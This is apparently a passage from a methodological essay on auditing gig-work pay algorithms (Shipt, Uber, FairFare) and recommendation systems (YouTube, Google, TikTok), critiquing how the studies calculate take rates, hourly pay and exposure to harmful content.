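The audit covered fewer than one in a thousand of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers. Organisers recruited participants through social media and worker forums, where people unhappy with V2 may have been more likely to respond. The 41% is therefore a poor guide to the share of all workers who lost pay, which Shipt could calculate by applying its old formula to its own records. The sample size doesn't affect comparisons of individual orders, such as one that paid $14.00 and would previously have paid $19.07.

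Workers called a three-day work stoppage starting on 17 October 2020 and demanded the return of a transparent formula. Michigan Public (2020) reported that workers had also refused orders in April, May and July, and that a few had protested outside the offices of Target and Shipt. The campaign received press coverage, but Shipt did not meet its main demand. Shipt's *Shopper Pay* guide, last updated in July 2025, still describes pay that depends on estimated effort and gives no formula.

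In February 2022, Shipt introduced a minimum, promising in *A Refresher on Shopper Pay* (2022) that every offer would pay at least $16 an hour, with higher minimums in some cities. The company said it had listened to workers who wanted pay that was easier to understand, but the announcement does not link the change to the audit. The guarantee depends on Shipt's estimate of how long an order will take, so an order estimated at 45 minutes can pay as little as $12. A worker who takes 75 minutes to complete that $12 order earns $9.60 an hour.

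When the paper appeared in 2022, no worker group had used the Calculator without researchers, mainly because someone still had to analyse the data. Calacci later worked with the Colorado drivers and, according to Penn State, now helps direct the Workers Algorithm Observatory.

Minnesota later secured better access to pay records for Shipt workers. The state had sued Shipt in 2022 for treating its workers as contractors, and *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Shipt over allegations of misclassification* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, gives the settlement terms. Shipt agreed to pay the state $800,000, keep accurate earnings records for three years and give workers their weekly pay records on request. It also promised not to retaliate against workers who complain about conditions. The announcement attributes the lawsuit to workers' complaints and does not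 mention the Calculator.

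## Measuring Uber's and Lyft's pay and commission when the formula is hidden

Shipt's auditors could compare every order with a published rule. Uber is harder to audit because its dynamic pricing sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, and Uber publishes neither formula. Auditors have mostly compared pay and commission before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so they have to consider what else changed at the same time.

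The main British study, by Binns and colleagues, covered 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. They found that after dynamic pricing began, real hourly pay fell, drivers waited longer for jobs and Uber took a larger cut of many fares. The evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others, and several figures depend heavily on how they were calculated.

### Matching payments to trips

The drivers' files came from access requests that Uber answered between October 2023 and December 2024. One table in each reply listed trips, with a field called "original fare", and another listed payments to and from the driver. The researchers matched the two by timestamp and calculated Uber's share of each fare:

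take rate = 1 − (driver's payment ÷ passenger's fare)

If a £20 trip matches a £14 payment, the take rate is 30%. For trips before February 2022, the researchers had a good check on this method because the payments table also listed Uber's commission, which was always 20% of the fare before 2021 and 25% afterwards. They don't report how many later trips they failed to match.

In February 2022 the commission entries disappeared, and "original fare" no longer seemed to show what the passenger had paid. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time, after the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers. Passengers began paying Uber directly, so Uber stopped charging drivers a service fee. "Original fare" apparently regained its old meaning in February 2023, when dynamic pricing began in London, and drivers and customers confirmed this. The study therefore has no take rates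 for the year before dynamic pricing began.

That gap matters because sources disagree about when Uber's commission became variable. Binns and colleagues date the change to early 2023. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for the Amsterdam lawsuit, dates it to 2022. If the page is right, the new system had already begun during the "before" year. Passengers' old receipts could help settle this because they show what people paid during the missing year.

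### What counts as an hour of work

Uber counts the time drivers spend driving to or carrying passengers as working time, but not the wait between jobs. The employment tribunal that heard the drivers' case counted all the time they spend logged in and available for work, and the Supreme Court upheld its view. From 2020 to 2024, drivers in the study earned an average of £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition but £15.98 on the tribunal's.

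The tribunal's definition better reflects what a day's work is worth. When demand collapsed in the pandemic, hourly pay fell sharply under that definition but much less under Uber's. However, some drivers also keep a competitor's app open while they wait. Their unpaid time on Uber may include paid trips for another company, so the lower figure can understate their hourly earnings.

Neither figure deducts fuel, insurance or the cost of the car. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after these costs, but the Oxford study did not measure them. Costs can reduce earnings substantially. Calacci and colleagues cite a worker-led study of 55 California drivers that put their earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses.

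### Lower pay or longer waits

Binns and colleagues compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after and adjusted both for inflation.

| Real average pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour logged in (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour driving to or carrying a passenger (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows differ because drivers spend part of their logged-in time waiting. Dividing the first row by the second shows that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If pay per busy hour had stayed at £37.01, the extra waiting would have cut pay per logged-in hour to about £19.64. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall.

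This makes it harder to blame the pay formula. Drivers wait longer when more of them compete for the same passengers, and drivers at a workshop with the researchers complained of a recruitment drive that had put "10,000 new drivers on the road". Dynamic pricing could also have lengthened waits by raising fares and discouraging passengers. Binns and colleagues accept that, without a control group, they can't separate its effect from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

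The researchers might have been able to construct a comparison group from drivers outside London. Dynamic pricing began in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, reached the rest of the UK by that summer, so drivers elsewhere stayed on the old system for a few months. Comparing them with London drivers would have shown whether pay and waiting times changed more where Uber had already switched. However, most of the drivers in the study worked in London, so the comparison group would have been small.

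Binns and colleagues also write that waiting time has risen by over an hour a week since 2022. That seems too little, because a fall in the busy share from 60% to 53% would mean about one extra hour of waiting for every four and a half busy hours. Their chart shows hours per day, so "a week" may be a mistake for "a day".

### Inflation and the 114 continuing drivers

The comparison covers a period of high inflation, so the choice of price index affects the result. Binns and colleagues used the Retail Prices Index, which rose by about 9% between the two years. The Consumer Prices Index, which economists generally prefer, rose by about 7%. With that index, the fall in pay per logged-in hour would be about 12% instead of 14%, and the fall in pay per busy hour, Uber's definition, would be about 1% instead of 3%. Before adjusting for inflation, pay per busy hour rose by around 6%.

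The average for all drivers can also change because different people are driving. Drivers who joined after the change earned more than the rest, which raised the later average. Binns and colleagues therefore looked separately at 114 drivers with records for every month of both years. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of these drivers and rose for 21.

Binns and colleagues call the drop for the 114 drivers larger than the one across all drivers. The printed figures show a smaller drop, £1.45 (8%) against £3.14 (14%), probably because the paper adjusts only the figures for all drivers for inflation. With RPI inflation of 9%, a real fall of 14% is a cash fall of about 6%, so the 114 drivers' 8% cash fall would be larger, at about 15% in real terms. The paper doesn't state whether the £18.52 and £17.07 are in cash, so comparing them with the £22.20 and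 £19.06 could be misleading.

Pay fell for 93 of the 114 drivers, which is the best evidence in the study that most people who kept driving were paid less. The comparison follows the same individuals, so newcomers' own pay can't skew it. But it can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because a rush of new drivers would also have lowered pay for most of the 114.

The winners and losers earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay diverged afterwards. As in the Shipt audit, the researchers had grouped people by the outcome, which would produce some divergence even if chance decided who gained. The two groups did not clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience. Those whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the jobs Uber offered them.

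### How a steady average can hide a larger cut

After dynamic pricing began, Uber's mean take rate was still 25%, but its median was 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, but on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which lowered the mean. For 54% of drivers, Uber's average take rate was above the old 25%.

A mean of percentages gives a £6 trip as much weight as a £50 trip. In the invented trips below, Uber's percentage cut has the same mean and median as in the study, but it is largest on the most expensive trips.

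| Passenger's fare | Uber's cut at a fixed 25% | New take rate | Uber's new cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | £1.50 | −10% | −£0.60 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 23% | £2.30 |
| £14 | £3.50 | 29% | £4.06 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 38% | £7.60 |
| £50 | £12.50 | 45% | £22.50 |
| **£100 in total** | **£25.00** | **25% on average** | **£35.86** |

Uber could truthfully say that its average take rate was still 25%, although it now keeps 36% of the money and the drivers have lost nearly £11. To detect this, auditors need to add up all the fares and all the payments before dividing. Binns and colleagues don't report this overall take rate, but they found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024.

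They attribute the increase to higher take rates on expensive trips, but two simpler causes may explain most of it. First, the researchers don't say they adjusted these amounts for inflation, and retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the two periods. Second, the earlier period includes 2020, when the researchers say Uber's commission was only 20%. If fares had kept up with prices and Uber had charged 25% throughout, its commission would have risen from £8.47 to between £11 and £12 an hour without any dynamic pricing.

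The evidence that Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips has a weakness too. The researchers grouped trips by take rate (Uber's share of the fare) and found that where it was higher, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less. Some of this pattern would appear even if pay were unrelated to fares, because they calculated the take rate from both. Suppose four equally long trips cover every combination of a £10 or £20 fare and £8 or £12 in pay. The trip with the highest take rate has a £20 fare and £8 pay, and the one with the lowest has a £10 fare and £12 pay.

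The chart therefore supports the finding that drivers no longer automatically benefit when passengers pay more. It doesn't prove the stronger claim by Reuben Binns in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing* (2025) that the more the customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. To test that, the researchers would need to group trips by fare and compare drivers' pay per minute in each group.

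### Whether drivers could still predict their pay

Drivers used to know roughly what a trip would pay. To test whether that knowledge still worked, Binns and colleagues trained linear regression models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years. The models had more than 60 pieces of information about each trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. The researchers scored the predictions with R-squared:

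R² = 1 − Σ(actual pay − predicted pay)² ÷ Σ(actual pay − average pay)²

A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A model trained on data from 2021 scored 0.837 on data from 2022, so drivers' experience should still have been useful that year. The table shows the later results.

| Model trained on | Score on 2023 trips | Score on 2024 trips |
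|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| 2018 | −9.888 | 0.630 |
| 2019 | −0.739 | 0.833 |
| 2020 | −5.625 | 0.711 |
| 2021 | −20.144 | 0.434 |
| 2022 | −54.023 | −0.219 |
| 2023 | 0.858 | 0.886 |

Models trained on 2022 data predicted 2023 very badly, with squared errors 55 times as large as those from always guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 data then predicted 2024 well. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing disrupted drivers' existing knowledge, but that drivers may gradually be able to learn the new patterns.

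The recovery is clear, but it is less certain that dynamic pricing disrupted the old patterns. Binns and colleagues write that models trained on data from before 2022 were consistently poor at predicting 2023 and 2024. But in their table, the 2017 model does well in both years, and the 2019 model scores 0.833 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, these models should have failed, especially in 2024, when the new system was in force all year.

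The failures in 2023 may have more to do with the data. Linear models can make absurd predictions when a field's meaning changes, and the meaning of "original fare" changed in February 2022 and again a year later. If the models used that field or a similar one, they could have failed even if pay still followed the same pattern. The data and code are public, so anyone can check this, for example by repeating the test with only distance, duration and time of day, which mean the same thing in every year.

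### Uber's response to the study

Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the figures. It said UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that every driver received a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber had earned. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber also called some claims "totally false" and said its average share had been stable for several years, though it varied by week and by driver.

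The total of £1 billion doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours. Uber's statement about its average share is consistent with the study's mean of 25%. The university's press release had announced a rise "from around 25% to 29%" without explaining that 29% was the median, and the BBC repeated the claim. Readers of either would reasonably have thought the study contradicted Uber on this point.

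Uber also calculates its share differently. Its weekly figures account for discounts to passengers and fees paid to third parties, while Binns and colleagues used the full fare and ignored both. Suppose Uber prices a trip at £20, the passenger pays £15 after a discount and the driver receives £14. The take rate is 30% of the full fare, but Uber keeps only £1 of the passenger's money. The researchers argue that the full fare shows what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Using the full fare is a reasonable way to judge whether drivers share in the value of their work, but it overstates how much Uber keeps on discounted trips.

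TaxiPoint also reported an estimate by Worker Info Exchange that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year. For this estimate, the group assumed that Uber's commission rose from 20% to 30%, as it says happened worldwide, rather than using the British drivers' files, where the mean commission was 25%.

### FairFare's estimates for Colorado

The Colorado audit, FairFare, did not have to match payments to trips, because the records Argyle fetched from drivers' linked accounts already contained the passenger's price and Uber's fees for each ride. Across 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024, passengers paid an average of $24.71, including a $2.82 tip. Drivers received an average of $13.60 in base pay, and Uber charged an average of $7.44 in fees.

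Calacci and colleagues report an overall take rate of 30%. By their own formula, which divides Uber's fees by the price without the tip, these averages give 34%:

$7.44 ÷ ($24.71 − $2.82) = 34%

They may have averaged the percentages for individual rides, or left the tips in, since $7.44 is 30% of $24.71. The difference matters because Uber could challenge the number when organisers quote it to legislators.

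Calacci and colleagues also removed every ride with a negative take rate, which raises the average. In the invented example above, leaving out the £6 trip would raise Uber's mean take rate from 25% to 34%. FairFare's 30% is therefore not directly comparable with the British 25%, which includes trips on which Uber lost money.

The take rate in Colorado peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. Calacci and colleagues believe that Uber introduced algorithmic pay in many US markets in early 2022, so its take rate seems to have fallen under the new system. They don't draw that conclusion, because Uber doesn't disclose when it changed its pricing in each area. The sample also has only 45 drivers, so a change in who was driving could have affected the trend.

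The researchers found that Uber most often took about 39% of the fare on surge rides, when high demand raises the price, compared with 27% on other rides. But its average take rate on surge rides was 31%, barely above the 30% average for all rides. On airport rides, the most common take rate was slightly higher than on other rides, but the average was only 29%. The evidence that Uber takes a larger share of surge and airport fares is therefore weak.

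In a short survey before they saw their own results, drivers guessed on average that Uber took 55%, and they thought 21% would be fair. The real figure for these drivers was 33%. Uber did take more than they considered fair, but an audit based on their guesses would have greatly exaggerated its share.

FairFare produced no estimate for Lyft because Argyle's Lyft records lacked the passenger's price. Since 1 February 2025, Colorado's transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75, has required ride-hailing companies to show drivers, on one screen after each drop-off, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. Uber and Lyft drivers can take screenshots of that screen, so auditors could now calculate Lyft's take rate with the method they used for Shipt.

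FairFare's part in passing the law is hard to measure. Two union officers told the researchers that the data helped them prepare for negotiations with the companies and decide what to demand. Calacci and colleagues caution that the officers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, and one of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union. The union's earlier bill had failed without such data, but other things may have differed between the two attempts. The law that passed sets neither a minimum wage nor a limit on Uber's share.

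### An American study with a comparison group

By November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the United States had joined FairFare. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) used a later version of the data, covering 1.91 million trips by 647 Uber drivers in 46 states. The study is a preliminary draft, so its figures may change, but it addresses the main weakness of the British audit.

Between March and September 2022, Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with algorithmic pay, at different times in different places. Some states kept the old rates. Kala compared the change in pay where Uber had switched with the change where it had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts changes common to both groups. If pay per trip falls by $1.50 in places that switch and by $0.50 in places that don't, the estimated effect of the switch is a fall of $1.

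Kala estimates that algorithmic pay reduced drivers' base pay by $1 per trip, or 6.3%, after accounting for the type of trip and the driver. Fares fell by $2.88, more than base pay did, which suggests that Uber did not simply keep what drivers lost. The wait between trips fell by 1.68 minutes. In the British results, by contrast, passengers paid more and drivers waited longer.

Shorter waits partly offset the lower pay per trip. The average trip in Kala's data lasted 16.2 minutes, paid $16.22 and was followed by a 17.4-minute wait, or about $28.90 an hour. Taking $1 off the pay and 1.68 minutes off the wait gives about $28.60 an hour. By this rough calculation, drivers lost 6% per trip but only about 1% per hour. However, Kala counts only waits of less than an hour, so the data leave out the longest gaps in a driver's day.

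Kala also tested whether Uber tailors pay to individuals. The theory is that Uber uses the jobs a driver turns down to learn how little that driver will accept. Drivers who rarely rejected jobs lost more. For a typical driver, a rejection rate 10 percentage points lower meant losing about $14 more a month.

This is consistent with personalised pay, but it could also happen if Uber offers every driver the same mixture of good and bad rates and some drivers reject the bad ones. Those drivers would complete better-paid trips than drivers who accept everything. Under the old fixed rates, being selective would have made less difference to the pay for a given trip. Kala could not see rejected offers, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

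In Britain, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more jobs. Despite the apparent contradiction, this finding and Kala's can both hold, because the British study measured pay per hour and Kala measured pay per trip. Accepting a poorly paid job lowers a driver's average pay per trip, but it may raise hourly earnings if the driver would otherwise be waiting.

### Why American take rates disagree

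In Kala's data, Uber's take rate averages 23%. Hospitality Today's *How Uber's algorithm decides what you’ll pay* reports much higher figures from a study by Len Sherman, an executive in residence and adjunct professor at Columbia Business School. Sherman found that Uber's US take rate had risen from about 32% to over 42%.

The estimates may disagree partly because they count different charges as Uber's share. In Kala's data, drivers received 64% of the fare and Uber 23%, which leaves 13% for other items, such as surcharges. An auditor who counted everything the driver didn't receive as Uber's share would get 36% from the same trips. FairFare's fees include some charges and exclude others, and a different choice could move an estimate by ten percentage points or more even if Uber changed nothing.

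Sherman found an increase, while FairFare's estimate fell after 2022, and differences in definition don't explain this as easily. Uber may have raised its share in some places and lowered it in others, or one group of drivers may have been unusual. Kala's results are closer to FairFare's, but both studies draw on the same pool of volunteers, so one does not independently confirm the other.

Sherman also partly attributes Uber's improved finances to the new fare algorithms. Uber's cash flow rose from -$303 million in 2022 to $6.9 billion in 2024, according to Hospitality Today. This increase is weak evidence about commission on rides, because Uber also delivers food, operates in many countries and could have cut other costs.

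A complete audit would also need to study passengers. Consumer Reports found in 2026 that Uber and Lyft charged different people very different prices for the same rides. If one passenger pays $12 for a ride and another pays $18, and the driver receives $9 each time, Uber's take rate is 25% on the first trip and 50% on the second. Auditors could see from drivers' records that the take rate varied, but they would need to compare passengers to find out why.

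### The loss estimates in the Amsterdam lawsuit

The largest estimates of what dynamic pricing cost drivers come from the lawsuit that WIE International filed against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026. In November 2025, the foundation had sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using the system, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The foundation then commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the damage using data from British and Dutch drivers, and Richardson reports the results.

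| Average for affected drivers | UK, since 2021 | Netherlands, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income per year | £5,300 | €7,500 |
| Fall in real hourly pay | £3.44 | €7.15 |

If the annual loss is the hourly loss multiplied by hours worked, the figures imply about 30 hours a week in the UK and 20 in the Netherlands, which is plausible. The British hourly loss is close to the £3.14 that Binns and colleagues found. But their figure compares the years on either side of February 2023, while Oxera's covers the period since 2021, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

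To decide how much of the fall in real pay, if any, the algorithm caused, the court would also need to know what drivers would have earned under the old formula. Uber might not have raised its old rates in line with inflation. If a driver's pay had stayed at £20 an hour while prices rose by 20%, its real value would have fallen by a sixth under any formula. More drivers competing for work could also have reduced hourly pay. Oxera's estimate is a credible measure of loss only to the extent that it separates these effects from those of dynamic pricing.

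The figures are also averages for affected drivers. If Oxera counted only drivers whose pay fell, the average loss across all Uber drivers would be lower, since some earned more under the new system. Because the party seeking compensation paid for the estimates, Uber will probably commission its own.

Drivers allege that Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber categorically rejects the allegations against it. It told the Guardian, in a report carried by the Irish Examiner, that the percentage it keeps has stayed "relatively flat" and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. It also denied that it adjusts a trip's price to an individual driver's behaviour or uses which jobs a driver has accepted or rejected to personalise pay.

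The drivers' side can cite a 2023 remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the company could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers" by using their preferences or behaviour. He could have meant choosing which driver sees a trip without changing the pay, so the remark doesn't necessarily contradict Uber's denial. Completed trips can't show whether Uber offered two drivers different pay for the same trip at the same moment, because only one driver completes each trip. To check that, auditors would need Uber's log of offers, including those that drivers declined.

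## Measuring what recommendation systems show people

A viewing history, like a driver's trip records, often leaves out what the platform offered and the person turned down. Auditors of a recommendation system have to decide what to count, how to classify it and what to compare it with.

### From a feed to a percentage

An audit can measure recommendations by counting the videos a site suggests, but counting the videos people watch measures something else and can give a very different result. Suppose someone watches 10 YouTube videos, and the site lists 20 suggestions beside each. If 4 of those 200 suggestions are harmful and one of them is among the 10 videos the person watches, harmful videos make up 2% of what YouTube recommended but 10% of what the person watched.

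Next, someone has to decide which items count as harmful. Mistakes distort the results most when harmful items are rare. Suppose 1% of videos are harmful, and software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all videos, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the flagged videos will be harmless. Auditors can correct for this by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged videos by hand.

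The result also needs a baseline. If 2% of recommendations are harmful, the algorithm may recommend harmful videos disproportionately, or they may make up 2% of the videos available to it. X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each timeline, as Bekavac and Mayer describe, but contributors' records don't include the ones it rejects. Outsiders can't easily sample from everything on a platform either. *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for collecting TikTok data, describes sampling there as uncertain because researchers don't fully understand how TikTok recommends videos. Most auditors therefore use a baseline they can observe, such as search results or other people's feeds.

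Finally, an average can hide who sees the harmful items. Imagine 100 people who each see 1,000 videos in a month.

| Number of people | Harmful videos each person sees | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 2 | 70 |
| 5 | 186 | 930 |
| **100** | **10 on average** | **1,000** |

Suppose 100 people are each shown 1,000 videos, and they see an average of 10 harmful videos each, or 1% of their feeds. Five people account for 930 of the 1,000 harmful views, while 60 people see nothing harmful, so the median is zero. The average would be the same if all 100 people saw 10 harmful videos each, but the problem would affect far more people. Auditors should therefore report the average, the share of people who saw anything harmful (here 40%) and the share of exposure that falls on the most exposed 5% (here 93%).

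The average is also sensitive to who joined the study. Without one of the five heavily exposed people, it would drop from 10 to about 8.

Exposure can also be concentrated by chance. If every video had the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful and the auditors recorded only 100 videos per person, about 10% of people would account for all the recorded exposure. As with the Shipt workers, auditors can test for this by comparing two halves of the records.

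### What Mozilla's volunteers regretted

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Each report included the video's title and how the volunteer had reached it. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of the volunteers sent 3,362 reports.

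The reports covered election conspiracy theories, false claims about Covid-19, scams, animal abuse and a sexual parody of *Toy Story*. Researchers working from a preset list of harms might have missed some of these. Wu and Xian argue that evidence of harm to even one user is valuable, regardless of how common the problem is.

Forty-one research assistants from the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports, using categories based on YouTube's rules. Mozilla estimates from their answers that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. The other 88% bothered a volunteer, but the reviewers would have let YouTube keep recommending them.

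Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", partly because 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure is weak evidence because recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time, according to a YouTube executive whom Mozilla also cites. If that is right, recommended videos would account for about 70% of the reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

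The number of reports per video watched is more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla describes the first rate as 40% higher, although these figures give 45%. Reporting habits could explain some of the gap, because people may be less likely to report a video they searched for, and those who installed the extension may already have distrusted YouTube's recommendations.

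Neither rate shows how often volunteers saw harmful videos, because nobody counted the ones they didn't report. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules. Mozilla took the similarity to the volunteers' reporting rate, 13.9 per 10,000, as some support for its concept of regret. But if reviewers would object to only 12.2% of the reported videos, the rate for those videos is about 1.7 per 10,000. If volunteers came across rule-breaking videos as often as other viewers did, they may have reported only about one in ten of them.

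The same uncertainty affects comparisons between countries. Volunteers reported 17.5 videos per 10,000 in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. YouTube may police videos in other languages less well, but Mozilla accepts that reporting habits may also differ between countries.

Mozilla's data cleaning also affected the rates. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, which raises the number of reports per video. It also excluded two people who had sent 231 and 109 reports.

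### Logging visits to alternative and extremist channels

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what people watched on YouTube instead of asking them to report it. YouGov surveyed 4,000 Americans: a representative group of 2,000, 1,000 who had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment, and 1,000 frequent YouTube users. Of these, 1,181 installed a browser extension, which recorded their viewing for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. Only 97 of the 1,000 resentful people installed it, compared with 778 of the 2,000 in the representative group. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

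The extension saved a copy of each video page, which showed roughly 20 recommendations beside the video and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. The researchers combined lists from academics, journalists and groups that monitor extremism to classify 290 channels as "extremist" and 322 as "alternative". They describe the alternative channels as trying to legitimise discredited views.

These labels apply to everything a channel publishes. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels, so classifying it differently would reduce that total by about a fifth.

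Over the study period, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Alternative channels received 3.0% of all video views and extremist channels 0.5%. Viewing was concentrated, with 1.7% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. In this sample, 0.6% is about seven people, so the totals could have changed noticeably if a few others had joined.

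Participants who had watched any alternative or extremist video spent a mean of 26 minutes a week on alternative channels, but the median was 1.1 minutes, so the mean overstates typical viewing. The heaviest viewers of alternative channels also watched a lot of other YouTube videos, and their median total viewing time on YouTube was 29 hours a week.

People who had already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels. The equivalent share for extremist channels was 85%. YouTube rarely recommended either type beside other videos, but 48% of the recommendations beside alternative videos led to more alternative videos.

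To look for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme videos, the researchers applied four conditions one after another.

| Condition, in addition to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
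| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

In the last row, one visit in 10,000 sounds negligible, but 3% of American adults would be more than seven million people in less than six months. Chen and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound. The extension did not run on phones, and the test leaves out people who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. The data also predate the American launch of Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

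### YouTube's claims and the researchers' replies

YouTube says a 2019 change to its recommendations halved the time people spent watching recommended "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Chen and colleagues could not test this because they began collecting data after the change. If recommendations had already drawn people to extremist channels, those people would look like willing subscribers in the 2020 data.

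Mozilla replied that nobody outside the company can verify such claims, because YouTube does not explain which videos it counts as borderline. At a US Senate hearing in April 2021, YouTube's representative would not commit to publishing how often it recommends each video.

YouTube has also said that borderline videos get most of their views from links on other platforms. Chen and colleagues found that people came from another site in 52% of visits to alternative videos and 47% of visits to extremist ones, which roughly supports YouTube's claim. But the figure was 42% for mainstream news and 41% for everything else, so outside links were only somewhat more important for alternative and extremist channels.

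Chen and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithms were not sending people down rabbit holes in 2020. Their study seems to contradict Mozilla's, whose volunteers used the site in the same months, because the two measured different things. People who enjoy extremist channels are unlikely to report them as regrettable, and Chen and colleagues would not have counted a scam or a gory cartoon unless its channel was on one of their lists. YouTube could therefore have recommended many unpleasant videos while rarely leading newcomers to extremist channels.

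### What Google showed and what people clicked

An auditor can separate the platform's choices from the user's more clearly by recording both. Robertson, Green and colleagues did this during the 2018 and 2020 US elections for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). Their extension saved the first page of Google results, collecting about 105,000 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which sites those people visited overall.

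YouGov recruited the 2018 participants, including extra people with strong party loyalties. Another company recruited the 2020 group, using quotas for race, gender and age. The researchers identified unreliable news sites using an earlier academic study and ratings from the company NewsGuard. They scored each site's partisanship from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

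| | Shown by Google | Followed from Google | All browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in partisan score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| The same gap, 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |
| Unreliable news for the average participant, 2018 | 2.05% | 2.36% | 3.03% |
| Unreliable news for the average participant, 2020 | 0.72% | 2.03% | 1.86% |
| Participants who accounted for 90% of unreliable news, 2018 | 31.3% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
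| Participants who accounted for 90% of unreliable news, 2020 | 25.1% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats fairly similar news sources. The two groups differed more in the sources they clicked on, and most in the sources they visited across all their browsing. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices, rather than Google's algorithm, were the main reason people saw partisan or unreliable news.

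The partisan gaps support this better than the percentages for unreliable news, which are not strictly comparable across columns. For results shown, the researchers counted pages with at least one unreliable link, but for the other columns they counted individual links or visits.

The unreliable news links that participants followed also seem to have become much more concentrated. In 2018, 28.2% of participants accounted for 90% of them, compared with only 7.2% in 2020. But the researchers took the 2018 clicks from Google's activity log and the 2020 clicks from a tool that tracked the active browser tab, so the change may partly reflect the different method.

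The small partisan differences in the results Google showed mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms. Someone who searches for "election fraud proof" will get different results from someone who searches for "election results". The researchers attribute that difference to the searcher. This is reasonable for an audit of Google's ranking, but it gives little evidence of where the searcher got the idea. The data cover only desktop computers and predate the AI-written answers that Google now puts above many results. An auditor repeating the study would have to record and classify those answers too.

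### Reading a TikTok history

TikTok's export is closer to a record of what people were shown than YouTube's is. The app plays one video at a time, so even a video that someone swipes away after a second can appear in the history. The history does not record whether a video came from the main "For You" feed, the feed of followed accounts or a search, so treating every entry as a recommendation overstates how many videos the algorithm chose.

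For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected histories from 347 people, covering 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022. They recruited through Twitter and through Facebook advertisements aimed at Americans, and paid participants $5 to $20, but 52% of the participants lived in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. By comparing the histories, the researchers found 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate donations.

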